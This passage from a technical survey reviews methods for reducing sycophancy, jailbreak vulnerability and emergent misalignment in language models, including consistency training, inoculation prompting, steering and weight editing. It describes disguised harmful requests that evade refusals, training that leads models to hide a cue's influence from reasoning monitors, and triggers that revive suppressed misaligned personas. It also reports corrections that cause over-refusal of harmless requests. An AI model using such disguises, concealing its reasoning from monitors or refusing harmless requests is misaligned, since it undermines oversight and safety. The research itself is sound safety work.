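where p is the probability under the model being trained. This is the usual loss for fine-tuning a language model, so BCT corrects the model through its data. It amounts to counterfactual data augmentation in which the model supplies the labels. The added opinion is sometimes correct, because the aim is to make the answer independent of the opinion, not opposed to it.

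Chua and colleagues measured how much more often a model picks a particular wrong answer when the prompt favors it. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a stated opinion raised this rate by 23 percentage points on question sets not used in training. After BCT on 10,000 examples, the increase was 3 points. It was 16 points for a control model fine-tuned on clean prompts with its own clean responses, so most of the improvement came from pairing the clean responses with prompts that contained opinions.

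BCT also reduced the average effect of eight other cues that it had not covered, from 43 points to 27, compared with 38 for the control. It generalized well to prompts containing a wrongly answered example (36 to 10) and to users who ask "Are you sure?" (50 to 17). It hardly helped when the prompt contained an argument for the wrong answer (67 to 59) or when the order of two options changed (51 to 49). Order is a different kind of cue because it adds no text for the model to ignore. When the training data used one phrasing of the opinion instead of many paraphrases, the average effect of the other cues fell by only 20%, not 37%.

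BCT lowered accuracy on clean prompts only slightly, from 62.9% to 61.5%, and the control scored 61.1%. But on tasks that instruct the model to repeat a user's mistakes, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, which suggests that the model had also learned to disregard some text it should follow.

### Matching activations instead of answers

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, asked whether it would work better to make the model process both prompts the same way internally. They first tested this with activation patching, which involves no training. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on a question without the user's opinion and recorded its activations at every layer and token. They then ran it on the same question with the opinion included, replaced its activations with the recorded ones while it read the prompt,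 and let it answer normally.

With patching, the model avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without patching and 65% with only one layer patched. The 86% is close to the best possible result, because the model would sometimes choose that answer even with no opinion in the prompt. The questions came from MMLU, a broad benchmark of four-option exam questions, and Gemma 2 2B answers 61% of them correctly. If its errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would pick any given one 13% of the time and avoid it 87% of the time.

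Patching requires a clean version of every prompt, which a deployed model doesn't have. Activation consistency training (ACT) therefore trains the model to produce the clean activations by itself. Let h(prompt) be the activations at one layer and one token in the model being trained, and h₀(prompt) those in the original model, which stays fixed. The loss is

L_ACT = average over layers and tokens of ‖h(prompt with opinion) − h₀(clean prompt)‖².

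ACT corrects the model through its training objective by applying an invariance regularizer to activations. It doesn't use the model's responses. Matching activations at every token made training unstable, so Irpan and colleagues matched them only at the tokens that the two prompts share at the end.

The comparison between BCT and ACT is better controlled than most in the earlier sections, because both methods started from the same kind of prompt pairs, changed only the attention layers, and were tuned with a search over learning rates. The table shows, in percent, how often each model avoided the user's wrong answer, followed by its accuracy on unmodified MMLU questions. The last column shows ordinary fine-tuning on prompts with opinions, but with responses that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote for the earlier study.

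| Model | Uncorrected | BCT | ACT | GPT-3.5 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.7 / 61.6 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.8 / 52.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 80.0 / 78.7 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 70.3 / 77.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 74.0 / 66.0 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 64.0 / 65.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 79.5 / 82.3 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 73.0 / 79.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 89.2 / 89.1 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 81.4 / 66.4 |

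BCT and ACT never differ by more than 2.5 points in how often the model avoids the wrong answer. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model, BCT helped a little and ACT made no clear difference. Neither method removed sycophancy. After ACT, Gemma 3 27B still picked the user's wrong answer 19.9% of the time, although its total error rate on the plain questions is only 16.7%. On Gemma 2 2B, ACT achieved about 15 of the 37 points expected from patching, perhaps because it could match only the end of the prompt.

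Which model wrote the training responses mattered more than the choice between BCT and ACT. Training Gemini on GPT-3.5's responses lowered its MMLU accuracy by 24 points and made it more sycophantic, while training it on its own responses lowered accuracy by about one point. Both runs tried to correct the model through its training data and used the ordinary loss.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), another change to the objective, gave inconsistent results. It raises the probability of the clean response relative to the model's current response to the prompt with the opinion. DPO was the best method on Gemma 2 2B, with 72.0% non-sycophantic answers, but the worst on Gemini, where it lowered the share from 86.0% to 73.0%.

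Irpan and colleagues did not train the corrected models any further, so it is unknown whether either correction would last through further training. They point out that a developer can regenerate the training data from the current model whenever the model or its guidelines change, which would make the correction easy to repeat.

### Requests in disguise

Many models refuse a plainly stated harmful request but comply when it is disguised in a role-play, between stretches of distracting text or among harmless requests. The disguise changes the model's response much as the user's opinion does in sycophancy, so Irpan and colleagues applied the same methods. They trained only on requests that the model refused when plainly stated and answered when disguised.

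BCT and ACT now gave very different results. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's average results on two tests of disguised harmful requests and two tests of harmless requests that look harmful.

| Correction | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT and ACT together | 6.6% | 75.7% |
| Responses from Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.6% | 85.1% |

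BCT prevented far more of the attacks than ACT but made the model refuse many more harmless requests. Part of the difference arises because the researchers picked the run with the best balance of safety and helpfulness on validation data. Some other BCT runs refused fewer harmless requests but were less safe. But no choice of settings brought ACT near BCT's level of protection on Gemini. The figures for harmless requests are uncertain because the two tests contain only 191 prompts in total.

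The training data contained no harmless requests, so nothing in it discouraged refusing too much. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding some would solve the problem, but they did not test this. Unlike in the sycophancy results, responses from an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, arguably gave a better balance than BCT did. Gemini 2.0 Flash was much closer in ability to the model being trained than GPT-3.5 had been.

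ACT's weakness varied by model. On one of the tests, it reduced the share of harmful requests that Gemma 2 27B answered from 71.3% to 13.5%, compared with 3.5% for BCT. On Gemma 3 4B, it reduced the share only from 88.8% to 72.4%, compared with 33.7% for BCT. The weakness is probably due in part to disguises that add text at the end of the prompt, because the plain and disguised versions may then share only their last token, which leaves ACT very little to match.

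### Whether BCT and ACT change the model in the same way

BCT and ACT can reach similar sycophancy scores through different internal changes. Irpan and colleagues tracked both losses while training Gemma 3 4B with each method. BCT made the answers to the two prompts agree but increased the distance between their activations. ACT reduced that distance but hardly lowered the BCT loss. So a model can stop following the user's opinion without processing the two prompts more alike.

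Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) added two more objectives in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. One matches the activations inside each layer's feed-forward block, and the other matches attention patterns, meaning how strongly each token draws on the others. Training on either of these or on ACT also lowered the other two losses, and all three methods shifted the model's activations in similar directions, while BCT shifted them in a different one. However, they analyzed Gemma 3 4B, on which BCT had barely worked. The effect of a stated opinion on its MMLU answers was 52.0 points before BCT and 52.4 after. The different direction may therefore be weak evidence of how BCT reduces sycophancy when it succeeds.

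Gautam and colleagues' results on sycophancy itself also disagree with those of Irpan and colleagues. Averaged over the five models Gautam and colleagues tested, 95% of the opinion's effect on MMLU answers remained after BCT, and 3% after ACT. Both studies included Gemma 3 27B. Irpan and colleagues found that the two methods came within a point of each other on this model, while Gautam and colleagues found that BCT reduced the opinion's effect from 45 points to 41 and ACT eliminated it. Differences in training may explain the disagreement. Gautam and colleagues trained small LoRA matrices, while Irpan and colleagues trained the attention weights themselves and tuned the learning rate for each method. Since Irpan and colleagues found no such gap, changing the objective doesn't always work better than changing the data.

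ACT's success was also narrow. On a separate test in which users describe themselves and their views before asking a question, the five models gave the sycophantic answer 90% of the time before training, 80% after ACT and 78% after BCT. A model with no sycophancy would score 50%. Almost all of BCT's improvement came from Gemma 3 27B. A model trained to ignore "I think it's A" can still adapt its answers to the kind of person who seems to be asking.

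BCT did better when the unwanted behavior developed over a long exchange. Gemma 3 27B starts to produce distressed-sounding responses when a user repeatedly rejects its answers. BCT nearly eliminated this, while the three activation methods made it worse. Most of such a conversation has no counterpart in the clean prompt, so an activation loss has little to match, whereas BCT only needs a calm response to imitate. But that training also raised the share of disguised harmful requests that the model answered from 49% to 87%. The model had apparently learned to stay engaged under pressure, including when it should have refused.

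### Hiding a cue's influence

When a model writes out its reasoning, it sometimes mentions the cue that influenced its answer, which helps anyone monitoring the reasoning. BCT trains the model to reproduce a response to a prompt without the cue, so that response never mentions it. The model could therefore learn to omit the cue from its reasoning while still following it.

Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, tested for this on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They used BCT to train both models to ignore one cue, arguments for a wrong answer, and then tested them with that cue and five others. Among responses where adding a cue had switched the answer to the option it favored, they measured the share that mentioned the cue. BCT reduced this share substantially for both models, including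 on cues it had not trained on. Controls trained on clean prompts mentioned cues about as often as before.

A more innocent explanation is that some answers switched by chance, because the test questions were very hard, with accuracy at or below about 25%, and the researchers drew only one response per prompt. If BCT removes the cue's real influence, a larger share of the remaining switches will be accidental, and in those cases the model has no influence to mention. That could account for some of the result on Llama. It fits GPT OSS less well, because there BCT reduced mentions of the other cues without reducing the average rate of switching toward them.

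Chua and colleagues would have had trouble seeing this effect in GPT-3.5. Before training, the model mentioned the user's stated opinion in only 4% of the responses that went along with it, and it never mentioned most of the other cues.

Imran and colleagues' alternative, rate matching, changes the objective so that it covers only the final answer. For each question, the model writes 128 responses with the cue and 128 without. Let p be the share of responses to the cued prompt that choose the favored option, and q the share for the clean prompt. Let T be 1 if a particular response to the cued prompt chooses that option and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then gives that response the reward

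−(p − q)(T − p).

Suppose the model picks the favored option 40% of the time with the cue (p) and 5% of the time without it (q). A response that picks it gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other response gets −0.35 × (−0.4) = +0.14. Training therefore pushes p down, and this effect stops when p reaches q. The reward doesn't depend directly on whether the reasoning mentions the cue.

Rate matching reduced switching less than BCT did on the cue used in training. On the other cues, the two methods worked equally well with Llama, but only rate matching helped GPT OSS. BCT failed with GPT OSS on those cues mainly because it made the model more likely to defend a wrong answer that the researchers had placed in its earlier turn. Rate matching did not significantly reduce how often the models mentioned the untrained cues, though GPT OSS mentioned the trained cue less often.

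Rate matching used 64 questions with 256 responses each, for a total of 16,384 responses. BCT used 2,048 questions but needs only one response per question, so it took much less computation.

### When the clean answer is already bad

Consistency training assumes that the model behaves well on clean prompts. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, deliberately broke this assumption by fine-tuning open models on greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user proposes a correct answer and the model confirms it. Many of the resulting models also confirmed wrong answers. BCT then increased this sycophancy by an average of 10.0 percentage points, and ACT by 18.8. BCT reduced it in 7 of 20 runs, which is not clearly different from chance, and ACT reduced it in only 2 of 20.

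Africa and Mani explain that these models' clean responses often contain sycophantic behavior, so consistency training reinforces it. That is plausible, but their example of a clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and contains no opinion to agree with. The models may have learned a general habit of praise and confirmation that appears even on such prompts.

The result depends on the fault. In models trained to exploit flaws in how their work is graded, BCT reduced the behavior by 48.5 points and ACT by 55.2. For a spurious feature in restaurant reviews, BCT reduced the error by 13.2 points on average and ACT increased it by 9.5, but both changes varied too much across runs to rule out chance.

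Starting from a finished chat model probably lowers the risk of making sycophancy worse. In a comparison of Llama models, consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions and left it almost unchanged in versions already trained on human feedback.

### Steering activations and weights

One way to reduce sycophancy through the weights is to estimate a direction in the activations that represents it and subtract that direction whenever the model runs. Results vary widely. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports a reduction in all 30 configurations tested, with larger reductions where sycophancy was higher to begin with. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), steering every layer at once lowered a judge's sycophancy score by 6.2 points out of 100 on 20 prompts, with a standard error of 4.2, so the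 true effect could be zero. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found no usable direction in either model it tested. It also describes earlier research in which steering worked only in a few attention heads in the middle layers.

Some of this disagreement comes from how sycophancy is defined. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) counts how often a model abandons a correct answer after the user challenges it, which is different from adopting an opinion that was in the prompt from the start. A direction that controls one of these behaviors may not control the other.

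A more selective method changes individual neurons. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) identified 10 neurons in Qwen3-4B that affect whether the model corrects a user's false premise, then doubled their activations. A developer could also write this change into the weights. On 50 prompts not used to choose the neurons, the model corrected the premise 72% of the time, up from 44%. On 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the rate rose from 49% to 63%.

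*A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) finds the neurons that best predict sycophancy and fine-tunes only those. It also cites work by Chen and colleagues in which training a few selected modules reduced sycophancy more than training the whole model.

Contrastive weight steering starts from two fine-tuned copies of a model, one trained to show a behavior and the other to show its opposite. If θ is the original set of weights and θ⁺ and θ⁻ are the two copies, with θ⁻ the sycophantic one, the corrected weights are

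θ + α(θ⁺ − θ⁻),

where α sets the strength. Changes that both copies share, such as adapting to the format of the training examples, cancel in the subtraction. Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger, who developed the method, applied it to sycophancy and found that it often generalized further than steering activations. It sits between the data and weight routes, because the developer computes the final change but needs examples of both behaviors to do so.

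Weight steering can change more behavior than intended. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) compared it with the paper's own method, which changes only a small part of the network, for making models refuse harmful requests. When both methods made models refuse equally many harmful requests, weight steering almost always made them refuse more harmless ones. Similarly, using weight steering to reduce sycophancy could make a model contradict users who are right.

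### A training-free edit against orders to lie

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, changed weights without fine-tuning to make models answer truthfully when someone orders them to lie. This problem differs from sycophancy, in which a model gives way to a belief that the user sincerely holds.

They wrote pairs of prompts that ask for a false or a truthful answer to the same 25 simple questions. For each input j of each weight matrix, they measured its average activity under the false-answer prompts, F, and under the truthful ones, T. The weight W that connects input j to output i then gets a score proportional to

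|Wᵢⱼ|(Fⱼ − 2.7Tⱼ).

The score is positive only if the input is more than 2.7 times as active when the prompt asks for a falsehood. The edit shrinks, deletes or reverses the sign of the 4% of weights with the highest scores in each matrix, depending on a strength chosen on validation data. Most of that 4% is unnecessary, since editing only the weights with positive scores worked equally well. Unlike the closed-form edits in a later section, this procedure doesn't calculate the weights that would produce a particular output.

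The researchers tested five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of questions that included orders to lie. On the first set, the share of honest answers was 63.0% without any correction, 77.4% with a system prompt demanding honesty, 78.7% with activation steering at one layer and 84.9% with the edit. On the second, it was 54.5% without correction, 53.8% with the system prompt, 74.8% with steering and 79.4% with the edit. Steering several layers at once still produced fewer honest answers than the edit, so the edit's advantage doesn't come only from changing more layers. The researchers did not compare the edit with fine-tuning or test it after further training.

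The edit reduced the models' general ability. MMLU accuracy fell by an average of 3.4 points across five models and by 8.4 points on Llama 3.1 8B. Steering lowered MMLU accuracy by 1.8 points on average, but by nearly as much as the edit on Llama. On a test of following precise formatting instructions, scores fell by an average of 6.2 points with the edit and 2.0 with steering. When the researchers allowed only settings that lowered MMLU accuracy by at most 2 points on validation questions, the edit still had the highest average honesty, so some of the damage was avoidable.

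Four of the edited models also complied 8 to 29 points less often with legitimate requests for fiction, role-play or counterfactual answers, mostly because they corrected the false statement that the user had asked for. Prompts that asked for wrong answers as part of a story produced a more effective edit than prompts that said to lie. This suggests that the affected weights respond to any request for a falsehood, whatever its purpose, which would explain the drop in compliance.

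When no one ordered Llama to lie but honesty had a downside, it lied about as often after the edit as before. A user who states a mistaken opinion doesn't order the model to say anything false either, so there is little reason to expect this edit to reduce sycophancy.

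## Traits that fine-tuning data teaches by accident

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can give a model a broad trait that the examples never show directly. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time after such training, and 65% of the time when the prompt resembled a coding task.

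Fine-tuning on bad medical advice, solutions that exploit flaws in grading, or odd tastes, such as a fondness for "out-of-tune recorder solos", has similar effects. One explanation, from Anna Soligo and colleagues, is that a model needs a smaller weight change to become misaligned in general than to become misaligned in only one area. Developers want the model to learn the useful skill in the data without the broad trait, so the methods below try to prevent the trait from forming during fine-tuning.

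### Asking for the trait during training

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced the same data method in two papers titled *Inoculation Prompting*:

1. The developer writes an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant."
2. The developer adds it to the training prompts and leaves the responses unchanged.
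3. The model is fine-tuned as usual.
4. The developer omits the instruction when the model is in use.

Tan and colleagues first tried this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered new prompts in English but still often used capitals. Training with the "malicious, evil" instruction almost eliminated emergent misalignment from three datasets, including insecure code. The inoculated models kept the narrow behavior from training, and their general ability to follow instructions was not significantly worse than that of models trained without the instruction.

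A simplified calculation may explain why this works. Let the log-odds that a model shows the trait be b without the instruction and b + c with it. Suppose b starts at −4 (a 2% chance) and training ends when the log-odds on the training prompts reach 4 (98%). If the training prompts don't include the instruction, b has to rise to 4. If they do, b and c receive the same gradient, so each rises by half the total increase. When the instruction initially has no effect (c = 0), b rises to 0, and the trait appears 50% of the time without the instruction. When the instruction already elicits the trait strongly (c = 6), the log-odds on the training prompts start at 2, so b only rises to −3, and the trait appears 5% of the time without the instruction.

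Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that elicit a behavior more strongly before training tend to inoculate better against it. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. The fifth involved a base model that did not follow the instructions. Their preliminary results also suggest that longer training weakens inoculation. This also happens in the simplified model, where training until the log-odds reach 8 raises b to −1, a 27% chance. But the simplified model overestimates how well irrelevant instructions inoculate, since they did little or nothing in most of the experiments.

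The method also works against spurious correlations. Wichers and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on restaurant reviews in which every review that mentioned ambiance had a high rating. Telling the model during training that such reviews have higher ratings recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation. But small changes in wording can matter. In a sycophancy experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

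Evidence on other side effects is mixed. *Objective Matters* (2026) found that inoculated models performed tasks about as well as ordinarily fine-tuned ones and were much less vulnerable to adversarial prompts. But one model that Wichers and colleagues tested, Qwen 2.5 7B, became more likely to follow harmful instructions.

### Penalties and temporary changes to activations

The usual way to prevent the trait through the objective is to penalize departures from the original model:

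L = L_label + λD_KL.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D_KL, measures how much the new model's next-token probabilities differ from the original model's. Adding it to the training loss as a penalty with weight λ resembles changing the data. In one of its two directions, the divergence is Σ p₀ log(p₀/p), where p₀ and p are the original and new probabilities of each possible token. Only −Σ p₀ log p depends on the new model, and this is the ordinary loss for training on tokens drawn from the original model. Computing the penalty on the fine-tuning examples therefore has the same effect as adding the original model's predictions for those examples as training targets, with the same weight. Those predictions conflict with anything new in the data, wanted or not.

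Another penalty, LDIFS, uses the squared distance between the two models' activations instead of their output probabilities.

Preventative steering changes the activations themselves while the model trains. It uses a persona vector, a direction in the activations that represents a character trait. To find one for "evil", researchers have the model answer the same questions under an evil and a helpful system prompt, and subtract the average activations:

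e = mean(h_evil) − mean(h_helpful).

A vector e for the trait is added to the activations h at one layer, only during fine-tuning, giving h + αe, where α is the strength. In the simplified model, the added term is like a fixed c that training cannot change. The vector supplies the trait, so training needs to change the weights less to produce it.

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) does the opposite. During training, it projects the directions that represent the unwanted concept out of the activations, so the model cannot use them to fit the data. Researchers have applied the same kind of linear concept removal to gender, but in CAFT the removal is temporary.

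Preventative steering and CAFT don't fit neatly into any one of the three routes. Both insert a fixed operation on the activations, as some weight methods do, but ordinary gradient descent on the training examples produces the lasting change. They could also count as changes to the objective, because the loss is computed on an altered network. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how well a directly computed weight change would work.

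### Several methods on the same models and data

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared most of these methods on Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model with LoRA on four datasets, one of insecure code and three of subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. They also tested another data method, which adds 5% benign examples, chosen at random or by a score. An example scores high when deliberately misaligned models predict its answer much worse than an aligned model does. To keep the test fair, they trained those misaligned models on other datasets.

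The table shows percentages averaged over the four datasets, first for the 7B model and then for the 32B model. The in-domain column shows how well a model learned the narrow behavior in its training data.

| Method | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, in-domain questions | Incoherent, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 18.8 / 30.3 | 35.7 / 44.4 | 18.1 / 7.7 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 / 4.5 | 34.6 / 31.7 | 14.0 / 6.1 |
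| Random benign examples | 2.2 / 5.2 | 35.5 / 41.2 | 18.5 / 7.4 |
| Selected benign examples | 1.0 / 4.5 | 36.3 / 40.7 | 13.4 / 7.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 / 2.8 | 19.2 / 18.7 | 1.3 / 0.0 |
| LDIFS penalty | 18.8 / not reported | 36.0 / not reported | 17.8 / not reported |
| Preventative steering | 0.8 / 0.6 | 22.8 / 13.1 | 4.1 / 0.2 |

Preventative steering suppressed the broad trait most, while benign examples preserved the narrow behavior best. On the 7B model, steering left insecure coding almost unchanged (51.3%, versus 51.6% without correction) but reduced harmful legal advice from 22.7% to 3.9%. An "evil" vector probably has more in common with harmful advice than with flawed code. Some of this loss may be desirable, since harmful advice is not clearly a skill worth retaining.

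Harmless tasks better test whether the model still learns the intended skill. One task was algebra with the operators' meanings swapped, in three versions. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on these from at most 1% to between 30% and 38%. With the KL penalty, the model learned none of them. The other methods had little effect on learning. On questions in Faroese, which the original model could not answer in the required form, no method lowered accuracy much. Accuracy was 41.6% with ordinary fine-tuning, 44.6% with the KL penalty and 48.8% with steering.

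Steering failed in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts. Ordinary training raised a 3B model's accuracy on school math problems from 66.3% to 90.7%. With the evil vector added at the strength used in the table, accuracy fell to 38.3%. Accuracy reached 87.7% with the KL penalty, 91.0% with inoculation and 91.3% with 5% benign examples. The vector probably made the model's attempts worse, so it had less to learn from.

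The methods differed in the information and tuning they received. Selecting the examples required several misaligned models, and the persona vector required many contrasting answers, whereas inoculation used a single sentence. Kaczér and colleagues tried several strengths for the penalties and for steering but did not search for a better inoculation prompt. Most results come from single training runs. The two penalties performed very differently, so whether a method changes the data, the objective or the weights does not by itself predict success. Changing the strength of the LDIFS penalty made little difference, which may mean that all the strengths tested were too weak.

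### When both traits should generalize

The KL penalty's good results may partly reflect the design of the test. If the wanted behavior is narrow and the unwanted one is broad, any method that limits generalization will look selective. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) therefore chose pairs in which both traits generalize. In one of their nine setups, the training data was dangerous advice about extreme sports, written in French. The model was supposed to learn to answer everything in French without becoming misaligned.

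The KL penalty did worst overall across the nine setups, which used models from several families, even though the researchers picked the best of three penalty strengths for each setup. They computed the penalty on unrelated neutral text, whereas Kaczér and colleagues had computed it on the training examples. On average, CAFT was also worse than the best methods at suppressing one trait while keeping the other. Inoculation prompting and preventative steering struck the best balance among the existing methods, but results varied greatly between setups.

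Riché and colleagues' own method replaces the instruction with a LoRA adapter. They first train the adapter on the unwanted trait alone, then freeze it and keep it attached while they train a second adapter on the task, and finally discard the first. On average, this suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the wanted one than inoculation prompting or steering did. The confidence intervals were too wide to establish how much better it balanced the two overall. A random adapter of the same size had almost no effect, so the method's effect depends on the trait the adapter has learned.

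Adapters also work when an instruction cannot elicit the trait. A safety-trained model refused instructions to produce hate speech, so inoculation prompting failed to suppress the trait after fine-tuning, but the adapter succeeded. Preventative steering worked in two of three such setups.

### Traits that come back

In the simplified model, restoring the inoculation instruction brings the trait back to 98%. Dubiński and colleagues found something similar after training GPT-4.1 on a dataset that teaches it to adopt Hitler's persona when a prompt has a particular format. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of answers to such prompts. In nine of ten training runs, inoculating it with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" suppressed the persona, but restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected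 characters", often brought the persona back.

Harmless prompts can also act as triggers. After inoculation against the effects of insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave some misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The original model gave no misaligned answers to that prompt. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the strongest triggers produce activations close to the inoculation prompt's, and that this closeness predicts a trigger's strength better than similarity of wording does.

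Benign examples can hide a trait in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on standard questions, but 22.3% of the time when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. The benign examples in Kaczér and colleagues' comparison may therefore have left some misalignment that general questions do not reveal.

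The triggers were weaker when a model trained on its own responses or on responses that included written reasoning. In an experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the original inoculation prompt 21.6% of the time after training on another model's responses, and 11.6% after training on its own. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 3.1% after training on responses with reasoning, compared with 18.4% in an earlier run without it. Reinforcement learning typically trains a model on its own responses, including their reasoning, which may help explain why Anthropic found that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in its production training.

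Another approach is to make the trigger unavailable. Riché and colleagues found no new triggers when they tested their basic adapter with prompts that negated or resembled the inoculation instruction. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, instead add a new token to the model's vocabulary. They train only the token's vectors to represent the trait, use the token as the inoculation prompt, and delete it before releasing the model. Half of the fine-tuning examples are clean and don't include the token.

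Inoculation with the token worked well for Qwen3.6-27B on extreme-sports advice. Given the English instruction, the model produced misaligned answers 32% of the time after inoculation with an English prompt and clean examples, but only 0.1% of the time after inoculation with the token. The token did not work for sycophancy or harassment. It also hides the trait without removing it. When Africa and Holmes used each model's weights to search for a trigger, they recovered much of the trait in Gemma and some of it in OLMo, but not in Qwen.

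### How preventative steering affects refusals

A persona vector can also affect behavior unrelated to its trait. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, a November 2026 audit, Tang, Murillo and colleagues fine-tuned three models on data that showed either hallucination (making up facts) or sycophancy. They varied the steering strength from 0 to 3 and tested whether the models still refused harmful requests.

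The table shows the results for hallucination. Attack success is the share of harmful requests in the HarmBench test that the model carried out.

| Model | Attack success, no steering | Attack success, strength 3 | Hallucination score, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Steering changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. Most of the drop in attack success occurred at steering strengths up to 1.25, where the hallucination score was still above 96%. This side effect was beneficial here, but it may have partly reversed damage from fine-tuning. Training on the hallucination data seems to have weakened refusals, since attack success without steering was much lower after training on the sycophancy data.

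For sycophancy, the changes were smaller and the two safety tests gave conflicting results. For Llama, attack success on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with unsafe requests on XSTest fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. For the larger Qwen model, attack success on HarmBench did not change overall, but compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points as the strength changed, so a test of general ability would not have revealed these effects. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small differences are uncertain.

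### Training after the correction

Kaczér et al., Riché et al. and Tang et al. do not report training their corrected models further without the correction. In the simplified model, continuing to train on the same data without the instruction would raise b to 4, just as if there had been no inoculation. For the KL penalty, Kaczér et al. cite some evidence that further training can undo the correction, from Soligo et al., who found that misalignment became general again after very little training without the penalty.

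*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested whether inoculating models at an intermediate training stage protects them when they are later fine-tuned on risky advice. One inoculated model gave misaligned answers to 21% of in-domain questions and 17% of other questions, compared with 49% and 41% for a model without the intermediate stage. Ordinary inoculation prompting during the harmful fine-tuning worked better on in-domain questions and about equally well on the others.

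## Writing a rule or a fact directly into the weights

The methods in the previous section all change the weights through training. A developer who has some idea of where the model stores a rule or fact can also calculate the new weights directly. The standard method treats one layer of the network as a lookup table and rewrites a single entry.

### Changing one entry

A linear layer with weight matrix W turns an input activation vector k, the key, into an output Wk, the value. For the layer to return a new value v\* for one key k\*, the change Δ to W must satisfy Δk\* = r, where r = v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the new value and the current one.

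Many matrices satisfy this condition, so the developer picks the one that disturbs the old keys k₁, …, kₙ least, measured by the sum of ‖Δkᵢ‖². Let C = k₁k₁ᵀ + … + kₙkₙᵀ. The sum then splits into one term δᵀCδ for each row δ of Δ, and each row has to satisfy δᵀk\* = ρ, where ρ is the matching entry of r. At the minimum, the gradient 2Cδ must be a multiple of k\*. Otherwise a small step could reduce the disturbance without breaking the condition. So δ is a multiple of C⁻¹k\*, and the condition fixes which multiple. Stacking the rows gives

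Δ = r (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

All the rows are multiples of one vector, so this is a rank-one change. It moves the output for any other key k by

Δk = r · (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

The ratio on the right is 1 for k\*. For any other key k, it is the share of the edit that also applies to that key, which is zero only if k\*ᵀC⁻¹k = 0.

For example, a layer might have two inputs and one output, where a value of +1 means "in Seattle" and −1 means "in Paris". Its weights are (1, 0), and it has four old keys, two at (1, 0.5) and two at (1, −0.5), so C is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. The Space Needle has the key (1, 1) and the value +1, and a developer wants to move it to Paris. The formula changes the weights to (0.6, −1.6). The last column of the table shows the result of ignoring the old keys and using the smallest weight change that works.

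| Key | Before | Rank-one edit | Smallest weight change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the Space Needle | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| (1, 0.5), a nearby key | 1 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| (1, −0.5), a more distant key | 1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Total squared change, four old keys | | 3.2 | 5.0 |

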